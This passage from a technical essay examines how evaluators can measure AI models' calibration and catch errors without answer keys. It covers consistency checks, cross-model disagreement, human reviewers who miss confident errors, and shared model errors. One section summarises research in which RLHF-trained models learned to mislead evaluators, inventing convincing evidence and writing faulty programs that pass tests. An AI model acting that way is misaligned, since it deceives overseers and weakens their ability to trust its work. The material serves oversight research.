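| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
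| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

For most models, accuracy on the whole exam rose by about 26% as much as accuracy on the revised questions, which implies that the revision changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the exam. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the revised questions right after the revision, compared with about 40% of the others. This fits the selection effect, since some of the revised questions had entered the exam because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard.

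Over the whole exam, each model's calibration error fell by about as much as its accuracy rose, which is what would happen if the model's confidence had hardly changed. The corrections removed between an eighth and a fifth of the error, so most of the overconfidence on the exam has other causes, unless many of the 689 unsettled questions also have wrong answers.

The audit may also favour the models. To find suspect questions, Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times and looked for strong disagreement with the answer key. This method would have been less likely to flag a wrong answer in the key if the models agreed with it. Models could also propose corrections, although human experts made the final decisions.

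The exam's organisers have also been correcting the answer key. The September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Scale Labs presents it as a successor for when models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point where wrong entries in the key prevent higher scores. But the update also replaced easy questions with harder ones, so comparing a model's calibration error on the two versions would not show how much of the error came from the faulty key.

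### Waiting for the answer

Evaluators can ask questions whose answers will only be known later. For example, a model can state the probability that a party will win an election, and evaluators can compute its Brier score after the vote. They don't need an expert to judge the answer, which cannot have leaked beforehand. LifeEval avoids the wait by computing probabilities from death statistics, but few subjects have comparable statistics.

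Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored models on two sets of forecasting questions with known outcomes. One had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. For the other, a language model wrote questions from news articles, and an AI search service looked up what had happened. The researchers' checks found errors in fewer than 5% of these looked-up outcomes.

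The drawback is the delay. A company that wants to know whether to trust a model's ten-year forecasts can't wait ten years, and by then it would be using another model. It could test the model on past events instead, but the model's training data may cover them. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a stronger model whose training data ends earlier can score worse than a weaker one.

Measuring calibration precisely also takes many questions. Among 100 independent forecasts made with 90% confidence, the share that comes true typically varies by three percentage points either way through luck alone. Real forecasts are often not independent, because one election or recession can settle dozens of them together.

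A model that is well calibrated on events three months away may not be calibrated on events in 2035. Evaluators can score only the questions that resolve soon, just as experts can mark only the easy answers, so both measure calibration on different questions from the ones that matter here.

### What contradictory probabilities reveal

A model may give a 50% chance that Argentina will win the World Cup and a 40% chance that it will survive the group stage. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because a team can't win without surviving the group stage. The example is adapted from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which proposed testing models for such contradictions when nobody can judge individual answers. The evaluator picks questions whose true answers must obey a rule, asks the model each question separately and looks for answers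 that break the rule.

A violation also sets a minimum on how wrong the confidence is. If a model gives confidence $c_A$ to a statement and $c_{\text{not }A}$ to its opposite, and the true probability is $p$, then

$$|c_A - p| + |c_{\text{not }A} - (1-p)| \ \ge\ |c_A + c_{\text{not }A} - 1|$$

If a model gives 70% confidence to a statement and 50% to its opposite, the two numbers are wrong by at least 20 points in total, whatever the truth is, because they should sum to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that a model's confidence in four competing options added up to far more than 100%, which shows overconfidence without any answer key.

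Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models of the time against four rules. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted any above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Some forecasts can move only one way over time, such as a running record | 42% | 16% |
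| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Random variation between replies explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simple rules but not on Bayes' rule, so harder rules may still expose mistakes after a model has learned the easy ones.

They also checked Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it should not change who is winning. In about 0.09% of 200,000 random positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures only three- to sevenfold, depending on the rule tested. A search designed to find positions where the program fails found up to nine times more failures than random sampling.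 A low violation rate may therefore reflect how the evaluator searched for failures as much as how consistent the model is.

Passing such checks does not show that a model is accurate. A forecaster that gives 50% to every yes-or-no question gives consistent answers to opposite or reworded questions. A model that is certain the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1878 is also consistent, as long as it is equally certain that the bridge did not collapse in 1879, the actual year.

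Consistency could still indicate which of several forecasters is better. To test this, Paleka and colleagues turned contradictions into money. They treated a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculated the profit a trader could make whatever happened. For an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{c_A(1-c_{\text{not }A})} + \sqrt{(1-c_A)\,c_{\text{not }A}}\right)$$

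Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of 0.01. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because ten points matter more near certainty.

They then compared these profits with Brier scores across forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. The most informative rule was that the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on those from the news. The rule about opposites was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. (A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also forecast worse.)

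Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for some of the link. All the consistency rules together gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Models' error rates on MMLU, an ordinary exam, gave 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency added only a little on this measure, though it did better on a second measure based on statistical variation. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that an overseer can tell which of one model's forecasts are wrong.

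Paleka and colleagues next built a forecaster that adjusts its own probabilities so that they contradict each other less. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues found a prompt that cut GPT-4's strong violations of the rule about opposites from 11% to 3%, but violations of the other rules rose slightly. If developers train models to pass these checks, passing will probably be a weaker sign of accuracy than it was in the original comparison.

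### Disagreement between models as a sign of error

An evaluator can compare a model's answers with another model's instead of with each other. If a question has one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one is wrong. So when two models disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, their average accuracy can't exceed $1 - d/2$. For example, two models that disagree on 40 of 100 questions have an average accuracy of at most 80%. If their average stated confidence is 90%, the evaluator can tell, without knowing any of the correct answers, that they are overconfident by at least ten percentage points on average.

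The limit can show that the models make errors but not that they are accurate, since two models that always agree may share their errors. It is also an average for the pair, so it doesn't identify which answers an overseer needs to review.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score individual answers. One model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, processes the question and that answer without writing anything. At each of the $T$ tokens in the answer, the verifier assigns a probability $p_t$ to the token that the first model chose. The score is

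$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

A high value means the verifier would be unlikely to write this answer. If the first model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the verifier gives "1942" a probability of 0.02, that token alone scores 50. A probability of 0.9 would score 1.1. The score doesn't depend on the first model's own confidence, so it can catch confident errors.

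The tests used seven small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the spread of the first model's own token probabilities. The gain was smaller on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where the averages were 0.62 and 0.58. A simpler method worked far better on GSM8K. The verifier solved the problem itself, and any difference between the two answers counted as a warning. This method reached an AUROC of 0.90 on model pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

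On MMLU, verifiers similar in size to the first model but from a different family did as well as much stronger ones, presumably because they make different mistakes from the first model. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the score worked better when the verifier was clearly more accurate than the first model. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA, where the two models' accuracy differed by only one point, the score's AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The spread of Mistral's own token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to gaps in knowledge that the two models shared.

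In every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. No such verifier exists for the strongest available model on its hardest tasks. The score can be computed without an answer key, but they needed one to find out where it works, so they could test it only on questions with known answers.

### Non-expert judges and a hidden expert key

Evaluators can also measure how inaccurate human judgment is. They choose questions that experts have answered but hide the answers from a group of non-experts. The non-experts judge the model's answers with whatever help they would have in practice, and the evaluators compare those judgments with the experts' answers. This simulates a situation in which nobody knows the answer. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

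The hidden key shows how to correct the verdicts. Suppose the non-experts accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $a$, they accept a share

$$r = 0.8a + 0.4(1-a)$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time, $r$ is 76%. A naive evaluator would conclude that the model's 90% confidence was 14 points too high. Solving the equation for $a$ gives the true accuracy of 90%.

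On harder questions, the non-experts may accept 60% of wrong answers because the mistakes are more convincing. A model that is right half the time then gets $r$ = 0.4 + 0.3 = 70%, and the old equation gives an estimated accuracy of 75%. A model that states 75% confidence would look perfectly calibrated while being overconfident by 25 points. The evaluator could detect the change only with an expert answer key for the harder questions, which was not available.

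### Why unmarked answers cannot reveal accuracy on their own

All these substitutes rely on some assumption that the evaluator can't test on the questions of interest. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that some assumption is necessary. When an evaluator has marked examples from one source and only unmarked examples from another, no method can work out a model's accuracy on the unmarked ones in every case without assumptions about how the two sources differ.

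Two imaginary worlds show why. In both, a model gets the same hard questions, gives the same answers, states the same confidence and has the same graded results on easy questions. But 80% of the hard answers are right in one world and 40% in the other. Any method that uses only the shared information must return the same accuracy estimate in both worlds, so it is off by at least 20 percentage points in one of them. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would also be identical in both worlds.

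The paper also shows that estimating accuracy in general is as hard as knowing the right answers. If two classifiers differ only in their answer to one type of question, the more accurate one gives the answer that is more often right. A method that could always find both classifiers' accuracy could therefore also be used to find the right answers.

With an assumption, the accuracy can become computable. In the earlier example of a map fitted on easy questions, 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones had a score of 0.9 on both the easy and the hard set. An overseer who trusts that this pattern holds can count how often the score appears in the hard set, where it is one answer in three, and solve

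$$0.6a + 0.2(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This gives the correct accuracy of one third without any marked hard answers. If wrong answers to hard questions instead received the score 30% of the time, the score would appear on 40% of the hard answers, and the same equation would give an accuracy of 50%. The overseer could not detect this error from the unmarked data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data* proposes a practical method, average thresholded confidence, for predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled examples. If the classifier gets 86% of the labeled examples right, the method finds the confidence level that 86% of those examples exceed. If 60% of the unlabeled examples exceed the same level, it predicts an accuracy of 60%. The method did better than earlier ones in tests with several kinds of distribution shift. It made large errors when familiar categories contained unfamiliar members, such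 as a new breed of dog, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about them.

Consistency checks and disagreement between models can reveal some errors even when evaluators can't check the answers, because a statement and its opposite can't both be true, however hard the subject is. But these methods establish only a minimum number of errors, and the true number may be much higher.

### How many solutions to open problems survive checking

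Evaluators can eventually learn whether solutions to research problems are correct, because experts or a proof checker examine them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

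*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes Aletheia, an agent in which one part writes a solution and a natural-language verifier looks for flaws. The agent starts again after each critical flaw until the verifier accepts a solution or the agent reaches a limit on model calls. The agent classified its solutions to 212 of the 700 problems as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these.

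| Verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and answered the intended question (included in the 63) | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the solutions that passed the agent's own screening were wrong. Repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one wrong solution passes. If a verifier wrongly accepts only 5% of flawed proofs and the agent makes 20 independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one flawed proof is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A verifier that looks reliable on single proofs can therefore accept a flawed solution for most of the problems the agent can't solve.

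Most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to narrow the candidates to 27 for the experts. Feng and colleagues accept that this may have made the grading less accurate. Without a check of the rejected attempts at the 488 problems that produced no accepted solution, nobody can say how many correct solutions the screening threw away, or calculate an AUROC.

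Measured calibration also depends on what counts as correct. Fifty solutions were valid but answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. If the agent had given each of its solutions 30% confidence, it would have been well calibrated for technical correctness but overconfident by more than 23 percentage points for answering the intended question. A proof in Lean would not have established which question Erdős intended.

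It is even harder to establish whether a solution is new. Feng and colleagues spent more effort searching for earlier solutions than on any other step. At one stage they counted nine new solutions by the agent alone, but they published five. The later *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists four. An evaluator who measured calibration on novelty at each of these points would have gotten a different result each time.

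These figures describe a system from 2025, and self-screening has become stronger since then. All ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 came with Lean proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. OpenAI's October release was much larger, and the proofs it withdrew or repaired in the first four days give only a minimum number of errors, because readers could not have checked hundreds of papers in that time. Unlike the Erdős study, neither release shows how often self-screening fails, because outsiders saw only the results OpenAI chose to publish.

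A fixed set of problems with full reporting avoids that selection. First Proof is one example. Its organisers released the referees' reports, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), so outsiders can compare them with what developers had believed beforehand, as with OpenAI's attempt on problem 2. However, First Proof's ten problems are too few to measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each solution 70% confidence would still get five or fewer right about 15% of the time.

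Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* offers a larger set, with 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, which checks the proofs, so evaluators need no answer key. If models also stated their chance of success in advance, the benchmark could measure calibration on problems that no human has solved. It would currently measure error discrimination badly, because GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, or about two, with $300 of computing per problem, and an AUROC based on two successes would be almost meaningless.

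An organisation that uses confidence-triggered review faces the reverse of the gap in the Erdős study. Its experts check only the answers in which the model has little confidence, so errors in the answers released without review go uncounted. The organisation can estimate how common these errors are by recording the model's confidence before anyone checks the work and also sending the experts a random sample of high-confidence answers. The sample may need to be large, because even if the experts find no mistakes in 100 such answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

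## Whether human reviewers miss the errors that models are confident about

The 3% limit assumes that the experts recognise every mistake. If they miss 60% of the errors in high-confidence answers, finding none in 100 answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 7.5% (0.03/0.4). An audit's reliability therefore depends on how well reviewers spot the errors that a model makes with high confidence, and they may miss more of these than of errors in general.

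### The miss rate for confident errors

A reviewer's overall miss rate is the chance of accepting a wrong answer. The quantity that matters here is the same chance for wrong answers in which the model had high confidence:

$$m = \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}), \qquad m_{\text{conf}} = \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong, confident})$$

If the two are equal, the model's confidence doesn't help predict which errors the reviewer will miss. If $m_{\text{conf}}$ is higher, the reviewer is more likely to miss the errors that the model is confident about.

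Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and is confident in 30 of them, and a reviewer who reads all 100 also misses 30 errors. The model's confidence and the reviewer are then equally good at exposing errors, but the 30 errors the reviewer misses could include all, some or none of the 30 the model is confident in.

| | Unrelated misses | Mostly the same misses | Mostly different misses |
|---|---|---|---|
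| Confident errors the reviewer would miss (of 30) | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Other errors the reviewer would miss (of 70) | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Miss rate for all errors | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Miss rate for confident errors | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Errors left if the reviewer reads everything | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors left if the reviewer reads only low-confidence answers | 51 | 36 | 57 |

When the reviewer and the model mostly miss the same errors, skipping review of the confident answers lets through only six errors that the reviewer would have caught. But an audit would also find only those six, so the organisation would estimate the error rate among its released answers at a fifth of its true level. When they mostly miss different errors, the reviewer would have caught 27 of the errors in the confident answers, so extra review time is much more valuable.

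### Why the misses may or may not overlap

Some questions are hard for both the model and the reviewer. These questions cause the reviewer to miss confident errors only if the model stays confident on them. If the model's confidence drops on hard questions, its confident errors are mostly on easier ones, where the reviewer is more likely to notice the errors.

A reviewer may also have learned the same misconception as the model. Someone who vaguely associates 1878 with the Tay Bridge won't object when a model gives it as the year of the collapse. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different model families also share errors, giving identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Overlapping training text could explain this, though the evidence is indirect.

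A well-written answer can persuade a reader who can't check it. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on users' own devices and found that its confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers. The study had no human participants, but it suggests that a reader would need outside knowledge to tell the two apart.

Other errors are specific to people or to models. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, people and models formed the plurals of invented words. Both sometimes turned "sungus" into "sungi", but only people made typing errors or replaced "fomputer" with "computer". *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs, although a flagged paragraph may not contain an error.

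A reviewer's miss rate can also vary widely by type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers. One AI reviewer found about half of the numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. If a model's confident errors were mostly false citations, this reviewer would miss far more of them than its overall detection rate of 41% suggests.

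### Human supervision at different levels of difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' errors with those of people checking the models' answers. The researchers tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. They rated each question's difficulty by the share of people expected to fail it. Participants, mostly non-experts, then judged whether a model's output was correct.

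The models made more errors on harder questions. Participants could tell that these questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers. If a model's errors rise from 20 to 60 per 100 answers and reviewers still reject only 20, they accept at least 40 wrong answers.

Models and human supervisors both made few errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are simple to check. Even people who can't solve an anagram can compare its letters with those of the proposed word.

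The study recorded whether models avoided answering, but not how confident they were. Later models avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead, so reviewers lost even this rough warning that a model might be wrong.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from a second model, called a reward model, that imitates human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program.

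| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, while faulty programs from before training usually failed the first one.

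Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Training therefore had little chance of teaching the model to answer correctly, but could still teach it to sound convincing.

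A partial replication of the study by Wen and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, using the reward model based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. The replication did not include the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is realistic, because people with little time can't check long texts either.

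The human results still show that people accepted more errors from these particular models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The faulty setup does resemble training on questions that graders can't check, so the risk may be greatest on hard tasks, where overseers most need reliable review. Wen and colleagues recorded the evaluators' confidence but not the model's, so it is unknown whether the most persuasive errors were also the ones the model was most confident about.

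### Reviewers who know that the model is usually right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, so a reviewer who expects a model to be right may give too little weight to signs of an error. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-option questions from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was right most of the time. The researchers gave each person three questions that the model got right when asked directly and one that it got wrong.

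After the conversation, participants were right on 71% of the questions, compared with the 75% they would have gotten right by always accepting the model's direct answer. That answer was wrong in 192 cases. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of them and accepted the wrong answer or stayed undecided in the other 120 (63%).

In 20 of the 72 cases where participants succeeded, the model's replies included an argument for the right answer. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in the replies, pieced together the right answer from what the model wrote, or both. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would produce fewer contradictions. It would also have high sample agreement, so reviewers who rely on questioning it may be worst at catching its most confident errors.

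Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the other participants when the model's direct answer was wrong, but not overall.

More time and internet access did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 people each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to look up, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

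Some deference is reasonable, and it can produce overlap even without any bias. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd that is four times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{odd})}{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{odd})} = 4\times\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})}$$

Suppose a reviewer notices a sign of error that is four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the answer has a 57% chance of being wrong and the reviewer should reject it, but if the model is right 95% of the time, that chance falls to 17% and the reviewer should accept it. A high confidence score next to the answer also leads the reviewer to accept it despite the sign of error. People who audit high-confidence answers should therefore not see the scores, at least until they have given a verdict.

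Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than people or the model alone. Part of that success probably came from people who knew things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, and the errors that remain may increasingly be ones that reviewers can't recognise either.

### Experts looking for flaws in medical answers and programs

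Specialists looked for the errors in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions. The collection includes 319 medical exam questions chosen so that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 got only 20% right. Clinicians judged the model's answers using the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

On the first 149 questions, the main reviewer, a medical resident, agreed with the model 69% of the time. If about 20% of the model's answers were right, the resident must have accepted at least 49 of every 80 wrong answers, or 61%. The researchers then told the clinicians how poorly the model had done on these questions. On the remaining 170, the resident's agreement fell to 58%, which implies that the resident accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. Other clinicians agreed with the model on 54% of the questions both before and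 after the warning, which implies that they accepted at least 42% of the wrong answers.

These miss rates may be too high, because selecting questions that a model failed also selects questions whose answer key is wrong. In 97 cases, neither of the two clinicians who judged the question chose the answer in the key. Some of these disagreements may reflect differences between medical practice in Britain, where many of the clinicians worked, and the United States, where the exam comes from.

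Programmers did much better. The collection also contains 325 faulty programs that GPT-4 had not recognised as faulty, along with 325 correct ones. Two annotators judged each program. They disagreed with each other or with the original label in only 32 of the 650 cases, so both must have recognised at least 293 of the 325 faulty programs, or 90%.

To call a program faulty, the annotators had to give an input on which it failed, whereas GPT-4 only had to explain its reasoning. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with anagrams. People catch a model's errors when they can test the answer directly, and miss many more when checking it takes the same knowledge as producing it. A research proof without a Lean version is probably more like the medical answers than the programs.

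A second expert can help find errors even when nobody can run a test. Two experts who reviewed arguments about surgery both found problems in 598 sentences, but only one of them objected to another 479. Some of those objections were probably false alarms, but others probably identified errors that the other expert had missed.

### Errors that AI models share

Organisations that are short of experts may use a second model as the reviewer, which works only if it makes different mistakes. Two accurate models often agree by chance, so a measure of shared errors has to correct for this. The usual correction is called error consistency:

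$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. If each model is right 90% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.91, then $k$ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made two changes for multiple-choice questions. They count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they use the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities, averaged over the questions:

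$$c_{\text{obs}}^{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Expected agreement uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. With $n$ options per question, it is

$$c_{\text{exp}}^{p} = \bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, the agreement expected from independent models is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a similarity of 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would.

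Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. In another test, nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

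More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more shared errors in total, because accurate models make fewer errors. But they can cancel the benefit of a more accurate reviewer. If two models have the same error rate $e$, the chance that one also gets a question wrong when the other does is

$$e+k(1-e)$$

As a made-up example, if two models each have an error rate of 40% and $k = 0.2$, the reviewing model fails on 52% of the other model's mistakes. If they each have an error rate of 10% and $k = 0.5$, it fails on 55%, even though the two models share far fewer errors.

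Because this similarity measure uses option probabilities, it rises more when two models choose the same wrong option with high confidence than with low confidence. But it combines everything into one number, so it doesn't show whether the errors that models share are the confident ones.

### Certifying shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extended the idea of consistency checks to pairs of models. Their method proves that two models share at least a certain number of errors, without anyone knowing the right answers. It works as follows:

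1. Pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, "61 is smaller than 72" goes with "61 is larger than 72".
2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims. One of the claims must be false, so the models share an error.
4. Divide this count by the number of pairs.

Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The method certifies a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models reject the true claim. The evaluator cannot distinguish these answers from correct ones, because they would look the same if the accepted claim were the true one. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, no method can certify more than 6% from these answers alone.

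The researchers tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and adjusted for some models' tendency to answer yes to almost anything. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the method certified at least 2% to 11% as false. It certifies the smallest share for the models that overseers would most like to use, because those models rarely contradict themselves. Careful human reviewers also rarely contradict themselves, so the method would reveal little about errors that people share with a model.

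Choosing a reviewer from another model family did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one kind of probe, that share fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared errors would occur even if the models' mistakes were independent, so a more accurate reviewer can help more than an unrelated one.

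Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether confidence reveals errors that two models share. Among claims that both probes accepted, they used the confidence of the less certain probe to separate false claims from true ones. The AUROC was 0.77 with one kind of probe and 0.71 with the other. A reviewer who checked the tenth of these claims with the lowest confidence would find that 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. Confidence therefore remains useful after two models have agreed, though most of the claims it picks out are true.

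### Measuring the miss rate directly

Of these studies, only the one by Gorbett and colleagues recorded both confidence and a second judge's misses and used confidence to look for shared errors. Both of its judges were machines, and it compared shared errors with claims that both judges rightly accepted, which doesn't show whether the second judge misses high-confidence errors more often than low-confidence ones. The human studies by Zhou, Wen and Recchia and their colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers but did not record the model's confidence in those answers, so they can't show how often people miss high-confidence errors.

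Researchers could test whether reviewers tend to miss the errors that models are confident about by using questions with a reliable answer key. Reviewers would judge a mix of right and wrong model answers without seeing the confidence scores. The researchers would then compare how often reviewers missed high-confidence and low-confidence errors, both overall and among questions of similar difficulty. The overall comparison would show how far an audit can be trusted, and the comparison at similar difficulty would show whether anything besides hard questions leads reviewers to miss the errors that models are confident about.

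A study would need roughly 90 errors made with high confidence and 90 made with low confidence to tell a reviewer miss rate of 50% from one of 30%. If 2% of a model's confident answers are wrong, the study would need about 4,500 confident answers to find 90 errors.

Until such results exist, an organisation can test its own auditors by planting known errors among the high-confidence answers they check. If the auditors find 40% of the planted errors, the organisation can estimate the total number of real errors in those answers by multiplying the number the auditors find by 2.5. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own, so confident errors discovered in the model's past answers are better test cases than invented ones. Even these may be too easy, because the test leaves out the errors that nobody has discovered.

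## Using a strong model's confidence to find errors in a weak supervisor's labels

Developers often use reviewers' verdicts as labels to train and score models, so errors that reviewers miss affect both training and scoring. An overseer can use a capable model's confidence to look for these errors. When the model is confident that a label is wrong, the overseer can send the label to an expert or give it less weight in training. This could help most when the labels come from a weak supervisor, meaning a person or model that labels training data less accurately than the more capable model being trained could. However, the model may be wrong even when it is confident.

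### When a disagreement means that the label is wrong

Take questions with two possible answers. A share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the model is right with probability $a$, and the two make their errors independently. The model and the label then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$\Pr(\text{label wrong}\mid\text{disagreement}) = \frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

With 20% of labels wrong and a model that is 90% accurate, this is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

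| Labels wrong | Model accuracy | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Unflagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 26% | 69% | 3% |
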